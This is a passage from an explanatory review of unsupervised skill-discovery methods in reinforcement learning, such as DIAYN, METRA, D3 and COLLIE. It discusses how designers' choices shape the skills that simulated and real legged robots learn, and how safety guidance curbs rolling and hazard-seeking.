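To copy an expert, the agent multiplies the discriminator's probabilities for each skill across the expert's states and runs the skill with the highest product. If skill 1 gets 0.9 and 0.8 in two successive states and skill 2 gets 0.1 and 0.2, the products are 0.72 and 0.02, so the agent runs skill 1. The half-cheetah copied an expert that stood upright, flipped and fell on its face, but it could not copy a handstand. Across 600 tests on simpler systems, the discriminator's score predicted how closely a skill would match the expert, so a person could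 decline to run a skill with a low score. The experts in those tests were DIAYN skills from another training run, so they resembled the skills used to copy them.

### The same skill from a different starting point

All of these approaches assume that a skill does on the new task what it did in training. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, tested that assumption by starting a simulated humanoid away from where its training episodes had always begun. With METRA's skills, the same skill code then produced different paths. The policy receives the robot's coordinates as part of its input, so it can learn to walk north only from the places where it practised doing so.

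Their method, GenDa, builds on METRA and makes two changes. The first concerns stored experience. METRA records each episode with the code that was running, but the meaning of that code shifts as $\phi$ changes. A code that meant "north" when the robot recorded the walk may mean "east" a million steps later, and the old record then teaches the wrong pairing. GenDa relabels the episode with the direction that the robot actually moved in the current $\phi$:

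$$z_{\text{relab}} = \frac{\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)}{\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|}$$

Relabelling sets each episode's code to the direction in which $\phi$ moved, scaled to length 1, so an episode that moved $\phi$ by $(3, 4)$ gets the code $(0.6, 0.8)$. HIRO relabelled its old goals for much the same reason. Relabelling alone could push all episodes towards the same code, so GenDa adds a penalty for codes that are close together.

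The second change hides the location from the policy. An encoder maps the state to a vector $\ell$ and is trained to maximise $I(\ell;s) - I(\ell;\phi(s))$, so $\ell$ keeps information about the state but discards whatever $\phi$ already contains. Since $\phi$ mostly tracks where the robot is, $\ell$ mostly describes its pose.

For the main test, the researchers froze the skills and trained a controller on top of them for 20,000 steps, rewarding it only for reaching a goal. The goal was random except in the maze. The table gives success rates averaged over four seeds. CSF is the simplified relative of METRA.

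| Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Quadruped, hard maze | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

METRA's skills work reasonably well from the usual starting point, where they even slightly outperformed GenDa's on the quadruped, but they almost never work from elsewhere. A controller trained for more than 20,000 steps might have learned to work around skills that change with location, so the table may understate what METRA's skills could eventually do. But skills are much less useful if every new starting point requires a long period of learning.

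A version of GenDa without the encoder still covered a lot of floor during pretraining, but did poorly when the quadruped started at random positions. So floor coverage, the main measure used to compare METRA and its successors, does not show whether skills will transfer. The encoder also helped when the input was camera images. When the floor changed to unfamiliar solid colours, the quadruped kept 81% of its coverage with the encoder and 41% without it.

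Hiding the location from a skill's policy is a drawback when the best way to move depends on location. If one corner of the floor is slippery, a policy without location input cannot shorten its steps before reaching that corner. The controller still receives the full state and could avoid the corner, but it could not change how the skill walks.

### Why choosing among skills helps at all

Exploration, easier credit assignment and more meaningful actions could each explain why hierarchical agents do well, and most experiments cannot separate these explanations. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to do so in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks in which a simulated ant walks through a maze or pushes blocks. HIRO and similar hierarchical methods did well on these tasks, while non-hierarchical agents made hardly any progress.

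One study first varied how long each high-level choice lasts, separately for gathering experience and for training. For training, any length above one step worked, but longer choices were not consistently better. For gathering experience, longer choices helped in three of the four tasks and made no difference in the maze. Even when each choice lasted a single step, the hierarchical agent still made progress where ordinary agents did not.

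In a second experiment, they trained an ordinary, non-hierarchical "shadow" agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent collected. If hierarchy made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have done worse. It matched the hierarchical agent in every task except the maze, provided it learned from rewards summed over a few steps (three worked best). They conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy comes from exploration. They also report that ordinary agents can compete with hierarchical ones when they use simpler exploration methods borrowed from hierarchy.

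An agent explores more widely when it sticks with each random choice for several steps. If it moves one cell left or right at random for 100 steps, it typically ends about 10 cells from where it started. If it instead picks a new direction only every 10 steps, it typically ends about 32 cells away.

Nachum and colleagues note that their conclusions apply only to the tasks they studied, and they helped the hierarchy by expressing its goals as positions on the floor. Their hierarchies also learned each task from its reward instead of reusing skills from an earlier phase, so the experiments don't test transfer. Still, the finding agrees with earlier work by Jong and colleagues (2008), who also identified exploration as a key benefit of options but needed specially designed options and a lot of prior knowledge of the task to get it. Wayfarer's results also support this, since learning the values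 of its options seemed to help only slightly beyond using them to explore.

If the benefit of skills comes from exploration, an agent can get around the corridor problem by using its skills to gather experience, then training an ordinary policy over primitive actions on that experience. In the corridor, the agent would find the reward in cell 7 by running "right" twice, and the ordinary policy could then learn to stop there. The skills only need to take the agent near useful places, which is much easier than performing the task.

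### Learned skills against hand-designed ones

Almost all of these experiments compare learned skills with other learned skills, or with having none. Testing whether learned skills can replace hand-designed ones requires giving both kinds to similar agents on the same tasks. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (2021) comes closest to this. Its method, RAPS, gives a robot arm a small library of hand-written movements, each with arguments, such as distance or direction, that a neural network learns to fill in.

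The arguments make a fixed set of actions much less rigid. In the corridor, an agent with a single hand-written action "move $n$ cells" could earn the full 14 by choosing $n = 7$ and then $n = 0$ for the remaining steps. The designer would have needed to know that distance along the corridor mattered, but not where the reward was.

The researchers compared RAPS with a range of learned skills and other ways of defining actions in three simulated suites of arm tasks (Kitchen, Metaworld and Robosuite). All the agents used the same algorithm, Dreamer, with three seeds. RAPS did significantly better than every alternative, most clearly on the harder tasks. This held even when RAPS was rewarded only for success and the alternatives received a more informative reward that tracked partial progress. On the Kitchen tasks, the researchers also counted every low-level command that the arm executed, which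 is a stricter comparison because each of RAPS's hand-written movements contains many commands. By this count, RAPS's lead over agents that controlled the arm directly shrank, but it still did better on every task.

This is good evidence that primitives designed by hand with modest effort beat the learned skills available in 2021 on manipulation. However, the researchers who built RAPS ran the comparison themselves, with only three seeds, and it predates METRA, GenDa and the humanoid models. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) presents the same approach, with primitives designed "with minimal human effort", and reports that it outperformed earlier methods by a large margin in most settings.

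Newer discovery methods may not have closed the gap on these tasks. Park, Oh and colleagues write that GenDa's objective encourages large movements and hinders the small, precise ones that manipulation requires, a weakness it shares with METRA. The result may not extend from arms to walking, because a humanoid walking controller takes far more work to write by hand than a "reach" action does. A test like the one for RAPS, comparing a humanoid's learned skills with an engineer's walking controller as sets of actions, would check this.

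## Which design decisions remain with the designer

An engineer who defines the movement "move $n$ cells" has explicitly decided that distance along the corridor matters. A discovery method has no list of movements, but someone still has to choose the discriminator's inputs, the number of skills to train, when an episode ends and what to penalise, and each choice changes what the agent learns.

### What the discriminator receives

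DIAYN's best ant-navigation result came from showing the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass. Eysenbach and colleagues do this by replacing the state with a function $f(s)$ of it, so the reward becomes

$$r_z(s) = \log q_\phi(z\,|\,f(s)) - \log p(z)$$

and the agent maximises a bound on $I(f(S);Z)$. This quantity can never exceed $I(S;Z)$, because $f$ can only discard information, and the agent earns nothing for differences that $f$ discards. With the centre of mass as $f$, leg poses held on one spot earn almost nothing, so the ant has to travel.

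Eysenbach and colleagues did not use the centre-of-mass variant in any of their other experiments. It would probably hurt if the task were to press a button with one foot, because lifting a foot barely moves the centre of mass.

In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. They trained 100 skills with each of four set-ups and ran every skill for 20 seconds. They divided the range of each recorded quantity into 50 bins and calculated the share of bins the robot visited.

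| Input to the discriminator | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
| Velocities and the direction of gravity relative to the body | 49.6% |
| All of these, plus joint positions and speeds | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators, one each for velocities, gravity and joints | 58.7% |

The discriminator with the most information gave the worst coverage. Its reward rose fastest, but most of the skills consisted of standing still in different poses. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the agent scores well without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

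Their remedy averages the rewards from three separate discriminators. With 100 skills, the maximum reward is $\log 100 \approx 4.61$. If the robot stands still and only its joint angles identify the skill, a single discriminator that receives everything pays the full 4.61. With three discriminators, the other two are at chance, and the reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\log 1 + 2\log\tfrac{1}{100}\big) + \log 100 \approx 1.54$$

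If the poses also tilt the body in different ways, the gravity discriminator can identify them too, and the reward rises to 3.07. The robot can earn the rest of the reward only by moving differently under each skill.

The coverage figures include only velocities and gravity, so they leave out variation in joint positions, the only kind of variety that the full-information discriminator produced. The second row of the table is a fairer comparison because its discriminator received exactly the quantities that the researchers measured. The three-discriminator version scored 9.1 percentage points higher than that one, which Cui and colleagues report as a relative gain of 18.3%.

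Other methods select variables too, though less openly. METRA does so through its distance, and Wayfarer through its training to predict recent actions.

### How many skills, and how long each one runs

Eysenbach and colleagues tested how the number of skills affects performance, using a point moving in a box. They picked 25 goals spread evenly over the box and rewarded a controller for getting close to each one. The reward rose with the number of skills. The skills covered the box well enough that the controller had to choose only once per goal. Geometry explains much of the increase in reward. If each of four skills ends in the middle of its own quarter of a box one unit wide, a goal can be up to 0.35 units from the nearest end point. With 100 skills spread the same way, the maximum distance is 0.07 units.

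The number of skills needed grows quickly when there is more to control. Ten distances in one direction take ten discrete skills, but ten values for each of six joints would take a million. Continuous codes avoid listing every combination, but the designer still has to choose their dimension. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained skills for the four-legged robot ANYmal-D and limited METRA's codes to three coordinates. When they allowed more, the policy learned to ignore the extra ones. This may be specific to their method, which trains on mirrored copies of the robot's experience, since the original METRA experiments used four coordinates on a quadruped.

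How long a code stays fixed in training also matters. Cathomen and colleagues found that when they trained with a single code per episode, the robot tended to carry on as before if an operator changed the code partway through a run. They suspect that the policy infers its skill from its own state. For example, if only the "left" skill ever visits the left side of the floor, the policy can select its behaviour there from the robot's position alone, without using the code. They fixed the problem by drawing a new code several times per episode. DIAYN also trains with one code per episode, but its controller switches skills every 10 or 100 steps, so the policy may encounter combinations of state and code that did not occur in training.

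Switching skills more often, though, gives each one less time to earn its reward. If a skill takes ten seconds to reach a place that identifies it and skills switch every three seconds, the agent seldom gets there.

### What happens when an episode ends

*Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN) makes all skills equally likely, so the term $-\log p(z)$ in its reward is constant. The paper keeps the term because a constant reward still affects learning when episodes can end early, as in the hopper environment, where the episode stops when the robot falls over.

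Suppose there are 50 skills and the discriminator assigns probability 0.9 to the right one at every step. These are the total rewards, without discounting:

| Steps before the episode ends | Without $-\log p(z)$ | With $-\log p(z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 38 |
| 1,000 | −105 | 3,807 |

Without the −log p(z) term in DIAYN's reward, every step gives a slightly negative reward, so the agent does best by falling over at once to end the episode. With the term, every step gives a reward of about 3.8, so the agent gains by staying upright. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the reward is always non-negative if the discriminator beats chance, but this holds only in states where it does. A skill that enters states typical of another skill can still get a negative reward. Some of DIAYN's hopper skills also fell over immediately despite the incentive to stay upright.

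The agent's preference for balance therefore comes from two design decisions, ending the episode when the agent falls and including a term that favors longer episodes. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the term can be removed in an environment such as mountain car, where a weak car has to climb a hill and shorter runs are better. But the designer has to know the task to know that shorter runs are better, and the first phase of training was not supposed to require that knowledge.

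The number of skills also affects survival. With 4 skills instead of 50, the same discriminator would give a reward of 1.28 per step instead of 3.81, so the agent would lose about a third as much reward by falling. Raising the number of skills to get more variety therefore also strengthens the agent's incentive to avoid falling.

When all episodes have the same length, $\log p(z)$ is needed only if the codes are not equally likely. Cathomen and colleagues leave out the condition on length, but their episodes end when the robot's base tips by more than 100 degrees. Instead of using $\log p(z)$ to discourage falling, they subtract 5,000 from the reward when the robot ends up upside down.

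### What the penalties remove

Cui and colleagues add six penalties to their discovery reward, for vertical speed, rolling and pitching, motor torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, and collisions. The penalty for vertical speed is $2v^2$. At 1.5 metres per second it comes to 4.5, which nearly cancels the maximum reward of 4.61 for a perfectly identifiable skill. This discourages jumping, although none of the researchers decided that the robot shouldn't have a jumping skill. To notice the effect, a reader of the code would have to compare the weight of −2.0 with the logarithm of the number of skills.

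METRA has the opposite bias. It pays more for larger steps in $\phi$, so its skills move as fast as they can. Cathomen and colleagues gradually replace its reward during training with one that an earlier quadruped project introduced:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 10\,\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)-z\|^2}$$

The length of the code now sets the speed. If $z$ has length 0.5, a step of length 0.5 in the same direction earns the full reward of 1, while a step of length 1 earns 0.29. METRA's reward would be twice as large for the longer step as for the shorter one.

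### D3: choosing an objective for each part of the state

D3, the system in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, brings many of these decisions together and makes them explicit. The user splits the robot's state into factors, such as position, heading rate and height. Each factor gets its own code and its own objective, either DIAYN or METRA. The total reward is

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i r_i + \lambda_{\text{style}}\, r_{\text{style}} + r_{\text{reg}}$$

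where $r_i$ is the discovery reward for factor $i$, $r_{\text{style}}$ rewards a calm standing posture, and $r_{\text{reg}}$ contains penalties that always apply. The weights $\lambda$ vary during training and the policy receives them as input, so an operator can later ask for more or less of each factor.

Cathomen and colleagues compared ways of assigning objectives to position and heading rate. They measured diversity as the standard deviation, across skills, of the average value each skill produces. They then froze each set of skills and trained a controller to reach a target position and heading up to 15 metres away over rough ground.

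| Objective | Diversity of position | Diversity of heading rate | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, no factors | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
| METRA, no factors | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| DIAYN for both factors | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| METRA for both factors | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for heading rate | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |
| Hand-tuned walking controller | – | – | 87% |

METRA works well for position because a robot can keep moving away. A robot can turn only so fast, so its heading rate soon stops changing and METRA has little left to reward. Only the mixed version does well on both measures, though it isn't the best on either.

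The last two rows come closest so far to testing learned skills against an engineer's walking controller. Each result has a standard deviation of about 42 percentage points, so the gap between 80% and 87% means little. An agent that controlled the joints directly reached 0.4% of the goals.

The task required a position and a heading, and the designers had split the state into position and heading rate. This is the same kind of help as giving DIAYN only the ant's centre of mass. The result is good evidence that learned skills can replace a hand-tuned walking controller when the designer knows which quantities the task will involve. Every skill set in the table was also trained with the style reward and the penalties, so every method in the comparison had added guidance.

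The style reward encourages a base height of 0.55 metres, a level body and low torques, and heavily penalises contact between the ground and the thighs, shanks or base. It reduced the share of steps in which the robot's thighs touched something from 4.04% to 0.03%, and it made the position skills easier to tell apart. Cathomen and colleagues ran the skills on the real robot without further training, with a person setting each factor by hand.

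Adding a factor is not enough to get a skill. When Cathomen and colleagues added the position of a movable box, the robot seldom touched it, so the factor produced almost no reward, and two kinds of exploration bonus didn't help. In another version, they trained a second policy to choose among the walking skills, with METRA's reward applied to the box. It moved the box, but by ramming it. They list factorisation, choice of algorithm, hyperparameters and safety shaping as decisions the user still has to make.

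### Building in symmetry

A four-legged robot that can walk left should be able to walk right by mirroring its movements, so D3 adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience to its training data. This made the skills more orderly, in that opposite codes produced opposite turns, but training was no faster and METRA's factors often scored lower. When the researchers added a factor for each foot, mirroring suppressed lifting a single foot. Without mirroring, the robot learned to lift one foot but not the other three.

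Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, build symmetry into METRA's objective and networks instead. When the simulated ant, its surroundings and the skill code all turn by 90 degrees, the policy's actions turn with them, so learning to walk east also teaches the ant to walk north. They prove that in a fully symmetric environment this restriction does not lower the best achievable value of the objective, because at least one of the best solutions to the original problem is symmetric.

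The method covered more floor than METRA with both the ant and a camera-based quadruped, and a controller using its skills learned goal-reaching tasks faster. The experiments included only METRA as a baseline and used three to five seeds each.

The theorem requires the dynamics, the starting states, the distribution of codes and the distance to be symmetric. A slope makes the dynamics asymmetric, since walking uphill differs from walking downhill. Chang and colleagues also had to recolour the quadruped's floor, because a mirror image would not preserve METRA's colouring. They made the colour depend on the distance from the centre.

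Chang and colleagues made another choice that limits which skills the ant can learn. Their representation $\phi$ can contain parts that turn with the ant and parts that stay the same, but for the ant they kept only the parts that turn, because the others added little and seemed to introduce noise. As a result, the ant can earn no reward for standing up, which has no direction. Suppose the ant stands at the centre of the floor with its four legs in matching positions. A quarter turn leaves this state unchanged, so it must also leave $\phi$ unchanged, which is possible only if $\phi$ is $(0,0)$. If the ant then rises on all four legs at once, $\phi$ is still $(0,0)$ and the reward is zero.

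### Does mutual information only sort behaviours?

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* that mutual information mainly assigns behaviours to codes, so something outside the objective has to determine which behaviours are available to assign. In DIAYN, this is the bonus for random actions. In ASE, an earlier method for animated characters, it is recorded human motion, and in SDAX, a method for agile walking robots, it is a task reward for climbing or leaping.

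GGSD trains skills in a game between two copies of a robot. The opponent is usually a recent version of the agent and sometimes an older one. A high-level policy picks one of five or six skills every ten steps and trains only on the game reward. The low-level policy trains on the game reward plus a small mutual information reward. Its discriminator receives only the robot's own body state, so the agent can't make a skill identifiable by the opponent's position. After training, a person replaces the high-level policy and selects each skill by pressing a key.

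The four games are ant wrestling, ant fencing, air hockey between robot arms, and humanoid boxing. The boxing humanoid learned to walk, guard and punch. Five people, two of them authors, then steered the trained robots through mazes or used them to push a cube. They succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task, without further training of the skills.

Rho and colleagues' boxing reward has eleven terms, adapted from earlier work on boxing characters, although they write that a few lines of code can specify a game's rules. One term rewards the robot for facing its opponent, another penalises sideways movement, and hits to the head do 1.5 times as much damage. These terms partly specify how to box, just as rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces partly specifies how to play chess. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that the game limits which skills the robot learns, since boxing is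 unlikely to teach it to handle small objects.

An AI model described a video of each skill learned by GGSD, DIAYN, DADS and METRA, and the methods were scored on how much their descriptions differed. GGSD scored about twice as high as the best alternative on the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher on the arm. If the model found no meaning in a skill, every pair containing that skill scored zero. With five skills, one such skill gives four of the ten pairs a score of zero, and two give seven. The measure therefore favours behaviours that a person would recognise. This suits a method for human players but doesn't show that the other skills would be useless to a controller. The experiments don't remove either the game reward or the mutual information from GGSD, so they don't test the argument directly.

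Methods that add little to mutual information are a better test of whether the designer still shapes the skills, and their results fit the argument that the designer does. VIC's options in a small gridworld each learned to reach a different patch, with no recordings, game or task. But final states in a gridworld can differ only in location, so the choice of environment had already determined how the skills would differ. On a robot with many joints, different poses can satisfy the same kind of objective, as Cui and colleagues found when their discriminator received the full state. Even with its bonus for random actions, DIAYN produced running in one set of experiments and near-static postures in another.

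METRA is the hardest case for the argument that skill discovery needs another source of guidance, because it learned to walk from camera images without recordings, a game or a task reward. The argument still holds if METRA's temporal distance counts as that source, which seems reasonable because the distance gives walking a higher reward than posing. But then a choice of input variables or a rule for ending episodes would also count, and no method could be a counterexample.

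Maximising mutual information can discard behaviours as well as sort them, even though it can't make useful ones more attractive than useless ones. In the earlier example of an arm with three commands, the agent could use any of them, but the objective made it drop the only one that often raised the hand.

### Where each assumption goes

The table pairs the assumptions in a hand-designed set of skills, such as "reach, grasp, lift", with the decisions that replace them, and rates how easily a reviewer could notice those decisions.

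| Hand-designed action set | Counterpart in skill discovery | Visibility to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The list of behaviours | Input variables, factors and distance | Medium: the code lists them, but only training reveals which skills they exclude |
| The number of behaviours | Number of codes, or their dimension | High for the number, low for duplicates and gaps |
| The controller for each behaviour | A network trained on the intrinsic reward | Low: a reviewer has to watch the skills run |
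| The states where a behaviour may start | The states where training episodes start | Low: the policy accepts any state, including those where it fails |
| The rule for stopping | How long a code stays fixed, in training and under the controller | Medium: the numbers are plain, but lock-in appears only when someone switches skills |
| Care not to fall | The rule for ending episodes, together with $-\log p(z)$ | Very low: the term looks like a harmless constant |
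| Limits on force and speed | Penalty weights | Medium: a reviewer has to compare each weight with the size of the intrinsic reward |
| Matching left and right versions | A symmetry, in the data or the networks | High for the symmetry, low for skills it suppresses |
| The purpose of the behaviours | A style reward, a game or recorded motions | High for a named source, lower for the individual terms of its reward |

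## Unsafe skills and the human guidance added to prevent them

Discovery methods can learn skills that no engineer would include in a hand-designed set, such as rolling across the floor. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated half-cheetah with the discovery method METRA and found that it rolled at least half the time. A version that learned from camera images flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) report that a quadruped trained with METRA on camera images moved mostly by rolling.

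Learned skills also take agents to places a person would avoid. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) put an agent in a round room with four hazardous areas, and LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazardous areas.

All of this happened in simulation, where falls cause no damage and the hazards are areas of floor that the researchers marked. On a real robot, repeated flipping could damage the body or the motors.

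### Why the objectives favour these skills

METRA mostly rewards these robots for distance travelled, so a robot that first learns to roll, like the humanoid in the earlier example, gains little reward by changing. Discriminator-based methods also reward falling over, because the discriminator can easily identify a robot on its back.

Hazards attract METRA's agents for a different reason. METRA samples codes that point in every direction, including toward the hazard. Suppose the southern half of the floor is dangerous and the code points south. Each step south earns a reward of up to 1, standing still earns nothing, and each step north loses up to 1. In a 200-step episode, an ant that stays out of the hazard forgoes up to 200 in reward.

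Falling into a real pit would at least end the episode, and the agent would lose the reward it could have earned afterwards. But it would have to fall in many times to learn that.

### What a controller inherits

Hussonnois and colleagues measured how much of this carries over to a new task. In the round room, a controller chose a new skill at every step to reach a random goal from a random starting point. It received a reward only at the goal and no information about the hazards. The table shows its success rate and the average safety cost it accumulated.

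| Skills | Goals reached | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL, true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL, learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

The researchers who ran this comparison developed HaSD, which adds human preferences to LSD. SMERL first learns to score well on a reward, then looks for different ways of doing so. HaSD's skills had a 44% lower safety cost than LSD's and reached almost as many goals, even though the controller had no instruction to be careful. DIAYN's skills had the highest safety cost and reached the fewest goals.

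HaSD's controller still entered hazards. One likely reason is that its skills always started from the centre of the room in training, while the controller started them anywhere and switched skills at every step. A skill that avoids a hazard when started from the centre may not avoid it when started from the other side.

A task reward that penalises hazards helps, provided the set contains a safe skill to switch to. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) scored an ant's skills one at a time on tasks that penalised entering forbidden areas. When the ant had to go north, METRA's average skill scored −1,897, but its best skill scored 1,249, close to the 1,460 scored by the best skill from the paper's own method. An agent that tried all of METRA's skills would have found a safe one. When the ant had to stay within a limited area, METRA's best skill averaged only 265 over five training runs,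 with a standard deviation of 475, so some runs probably produced no good skill for the task.

The controller can do little about a missing skill because the skills are usually frozen. If every fast skill a cheetah has learned involves rolling and the task forbids rolling, the controller can choose only slow ones. An agent that controlled the joints directly could learn to run.

### A safety cost written by hand

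The most direct remedy is to tell the agent which states are unsafe while it learns its skills. Hussonnois and colleagues describe safety-aware skill discovery, a 2023 method in which the user defines safety constraints and a safety critic keeps the skills within them. A safety critic is a network that estimates whether an action in a given state will lead to something unsafe later. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduced the critic that this method builds on. That critic trains alongside the policy in one set of environments, then restricts the actions the agent may take while it learns a new task. Somebody still has to mark the unsafe states that the critic learns from.

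Adding safety to the objective also means balancing several rewards. *SLIM* (2024) does this in robot-arm tasks with several critics, so that combining safety with diversity takes little tuning.

Walking robots have tested the approach outside simulation. URSA, which Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, ran on a physical Unitree A1, learned a range of gaits from five hours of real-world data. Its skills are targets for the robot's average behaviour, such as its typical joint angles, compressed by a variational autoencoder into two numbers. The user writes a cost $c(s)$ that is zero or below in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. In the walking experiments, safe meant upright. The policy then maximises

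$$J = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\,V - \lambda_1(1-\lambda_2)\,D - \lambda_2\,C$$

where $V$ is the expected reward for walking forward steadily, $D$ is how far the robot misses the target behaviour beyond a tolerance, and $C$ is the expected total of future safety costs. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and adjust themselves during training. If the robot keeps falling, $\lambda_2$ rises. At $\lambda_2 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, safety has a weight of 0.9 and the other two terms have 0.05 each, so the robot mostly works on staying upright.

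As another safeguard, URSA never adds an example from an unsafe state to the store of 4,096 past examples it uses to pick behaviours to practise.

The guarantee depends on how the user defines the cost. URSA requires $C \le 0$. If every safe state has zero cost, this forbids any expected time in unsafe states. But if an upright step has a cost of −1 and a fallen step has a cost of 1, a robot that spends three of ten steps on the ground has a total cost of −4, ignoring discounting, and satisfies the constraint.

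URSA's skills covered four times as much of the range of average joint angles as those of two comparison methods. When the researchers disabled joints or whole legs, URSA did better than the alternatives in 5 of 9 simulated tests and 3 of 5 on the real robot, though the real-world results come from only two runs each. These tests measure variety and recovery from damage, not how many falls the safety cost prevented. People also had to bring the robot back whenever it left its training area, a danger that the upright rule didn't cover. Grillotti and colleagues suggest learning the safety boundaries from data.

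### Scaling the reward by how desirable a state is

Some behaviour is easier to show than to define. DoDont, the method in *Do's and Don'ts*, learns from short videos of things the agent should do and things it shouldn't. A classifier trains on pairs of successive frames and outputs $\hat p(s,s')$, the estimated probability that the pair came from a "do" video. Kim and colleagues began by using this number as METRA's measure of distance, so that desirable movements count as longer. They then rearranged the objective so that the classifier multiplies METRA's reward directly:

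$$r = \hat p(s,s')\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$$

Suppose running and rolling would each earn a reward of 0.8 under METRA. If the classifier scores running 0.9 and rolling 0.05, multiplying by these scores reduces the rewards to 0.72 and 0.04. The rearranged version worked better because the classifier influences the policy from the start, before $\phi$ has trained.

With videos of running as examples to follow and random movement as examples to avoid, the quadruped learned to run upright and covered more floor than the robot trained with METRA, which rolled. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. It also learned to run to some extent from just one good video and one bad one. Leaving out the bad examples made training much worse.

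Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their videos came from the same simulator as the robot, which would be hard to arrange in practice. Making a video of a quadruped running in the simulator normally requires a quadruped that can already run there.

A classifier trained on so few videos can also learn to rely on the wrong features. When Yang, Moerland and colleagues tested DoDont on the camera-based cheetah, it flipped in more than 35% of episodes. They traced this to the classifier, which used the colour of the ground to tell good frames from bad ones. In an unfamiliar place, it gave high scores to an upside-down cheetah.

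#### Asking a foundation model

Their own method, FoG, replaces the videos with a description in words. It also multiplies METRA's reward by a score, usually 1 for a desirable state and 0 for an undesirable one. When the agent receives numbers, the researchers describe the task and the state to ChatGPT or Claude, which writes the scoring function as code. For the cheetah, the model limited the body's angle to 1.57 radians, or 90 degrees. When the agent receives images, the researchers use CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches text. The score is 1 if the frame is closer to "agent stands normally" than to "agent flips over".

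FoG's cheetah had the lowest flip rate of the seven methods compared, and it covered about as much ground as METRA's. Researchers can also use FoG to request behaviors that are hard to define. When they asked for a "twisted" humanoid, a group of only ten viewers picked FoG's as the more twisted 90% of the time.

CLIP makes mistakes, and the cheetah flipped more often as the researchers added random errors to the scores. Coverage, the usual measure of success, barely changed, so it would not have revealed the problem. Yang, Moerland and colleagues note that an appropriate scoring function isn't guaranteed to be available. A score for a single state also doesn't reflect how the robot got there.

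The two hazard tests in FoG relied on the floor's colour because the cheetah and quadruped had no other sign of direction. To keep the cheetah out of the right-hand side, FoG used phrases like "ground is blue". A person had to know that this colour stood for danger, and repainting the floor would change which area the phrase ruled out.

#### Spreading a few labels

COLLIE starts from about 40 clips, each 20 steps long, labelled good, neutral or bad. It spreads those labels to other states using distances in METRA's $\phi$. Let $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from a state to the nearest bad, neutral and good state. The multiplier for METRA's reward is

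$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0}+e^{-d_1}+e^{-d_2}}$$

which is close to 0 near bad states and close to 2 near good ones. With distances of 0.5, 2 and 3, the multiplier is about 0.30. No extra network has to train on the labels, so there is nothing to overfit them.

Luan and colleagues measured coverage by adding a point for each safe floor square the robot visited and subtracting one for each unsafe square. They compared COLLIE with METRA, with a version of DoDont that learned from the same kind of labels instead of expert videos, and with a version of COLLIE that used a handwritten multiplier.

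| Task | METRA | DoDont, from labels | COLLIE | Hand-written multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, go north | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay within an area | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid a hole | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Quadruped with camera, go north | −201 | 115 | 128 | 113 |
| Humanoid with camera, avoid a hole | 22 | 76 | 81 | 75 |

COLLIE's clearest win is on the task of staying within an area. Its leads over DoDont on the camera tasks are well within the variation between runs. METRA, which uses no guidance, scored slightly higher than COLLIE on the ant's hole task, probably because the hole takes up little of the floor. An ant can offset walking into the hole by visiting more squares elsewhere, so the score is a questionable measure of safety.

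The labels in these experiments came from a program applying the researchers' rules, not from people. When the program labelled states near the boundary at random, the score for going north fell from 1,333 to 1,084. Cutting the labels from 40 to 10 lowered the score to 801, with large differences between runs.

COLLIE also assumes that successive states are about equally desirable, which is least true near hazards, where it matters most. Suppose one step separates a neutral state on a ledge from a bad one below it, and $\phi$ places them 1 apart. Ignoring the good states, the multiplier is 0.73 on the ledge and 0.27 after the fall. The agent loses some reward by stepping off, but the multiplier does not separate the two states sharply.

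#### Crossing a hazard to reach safe ground

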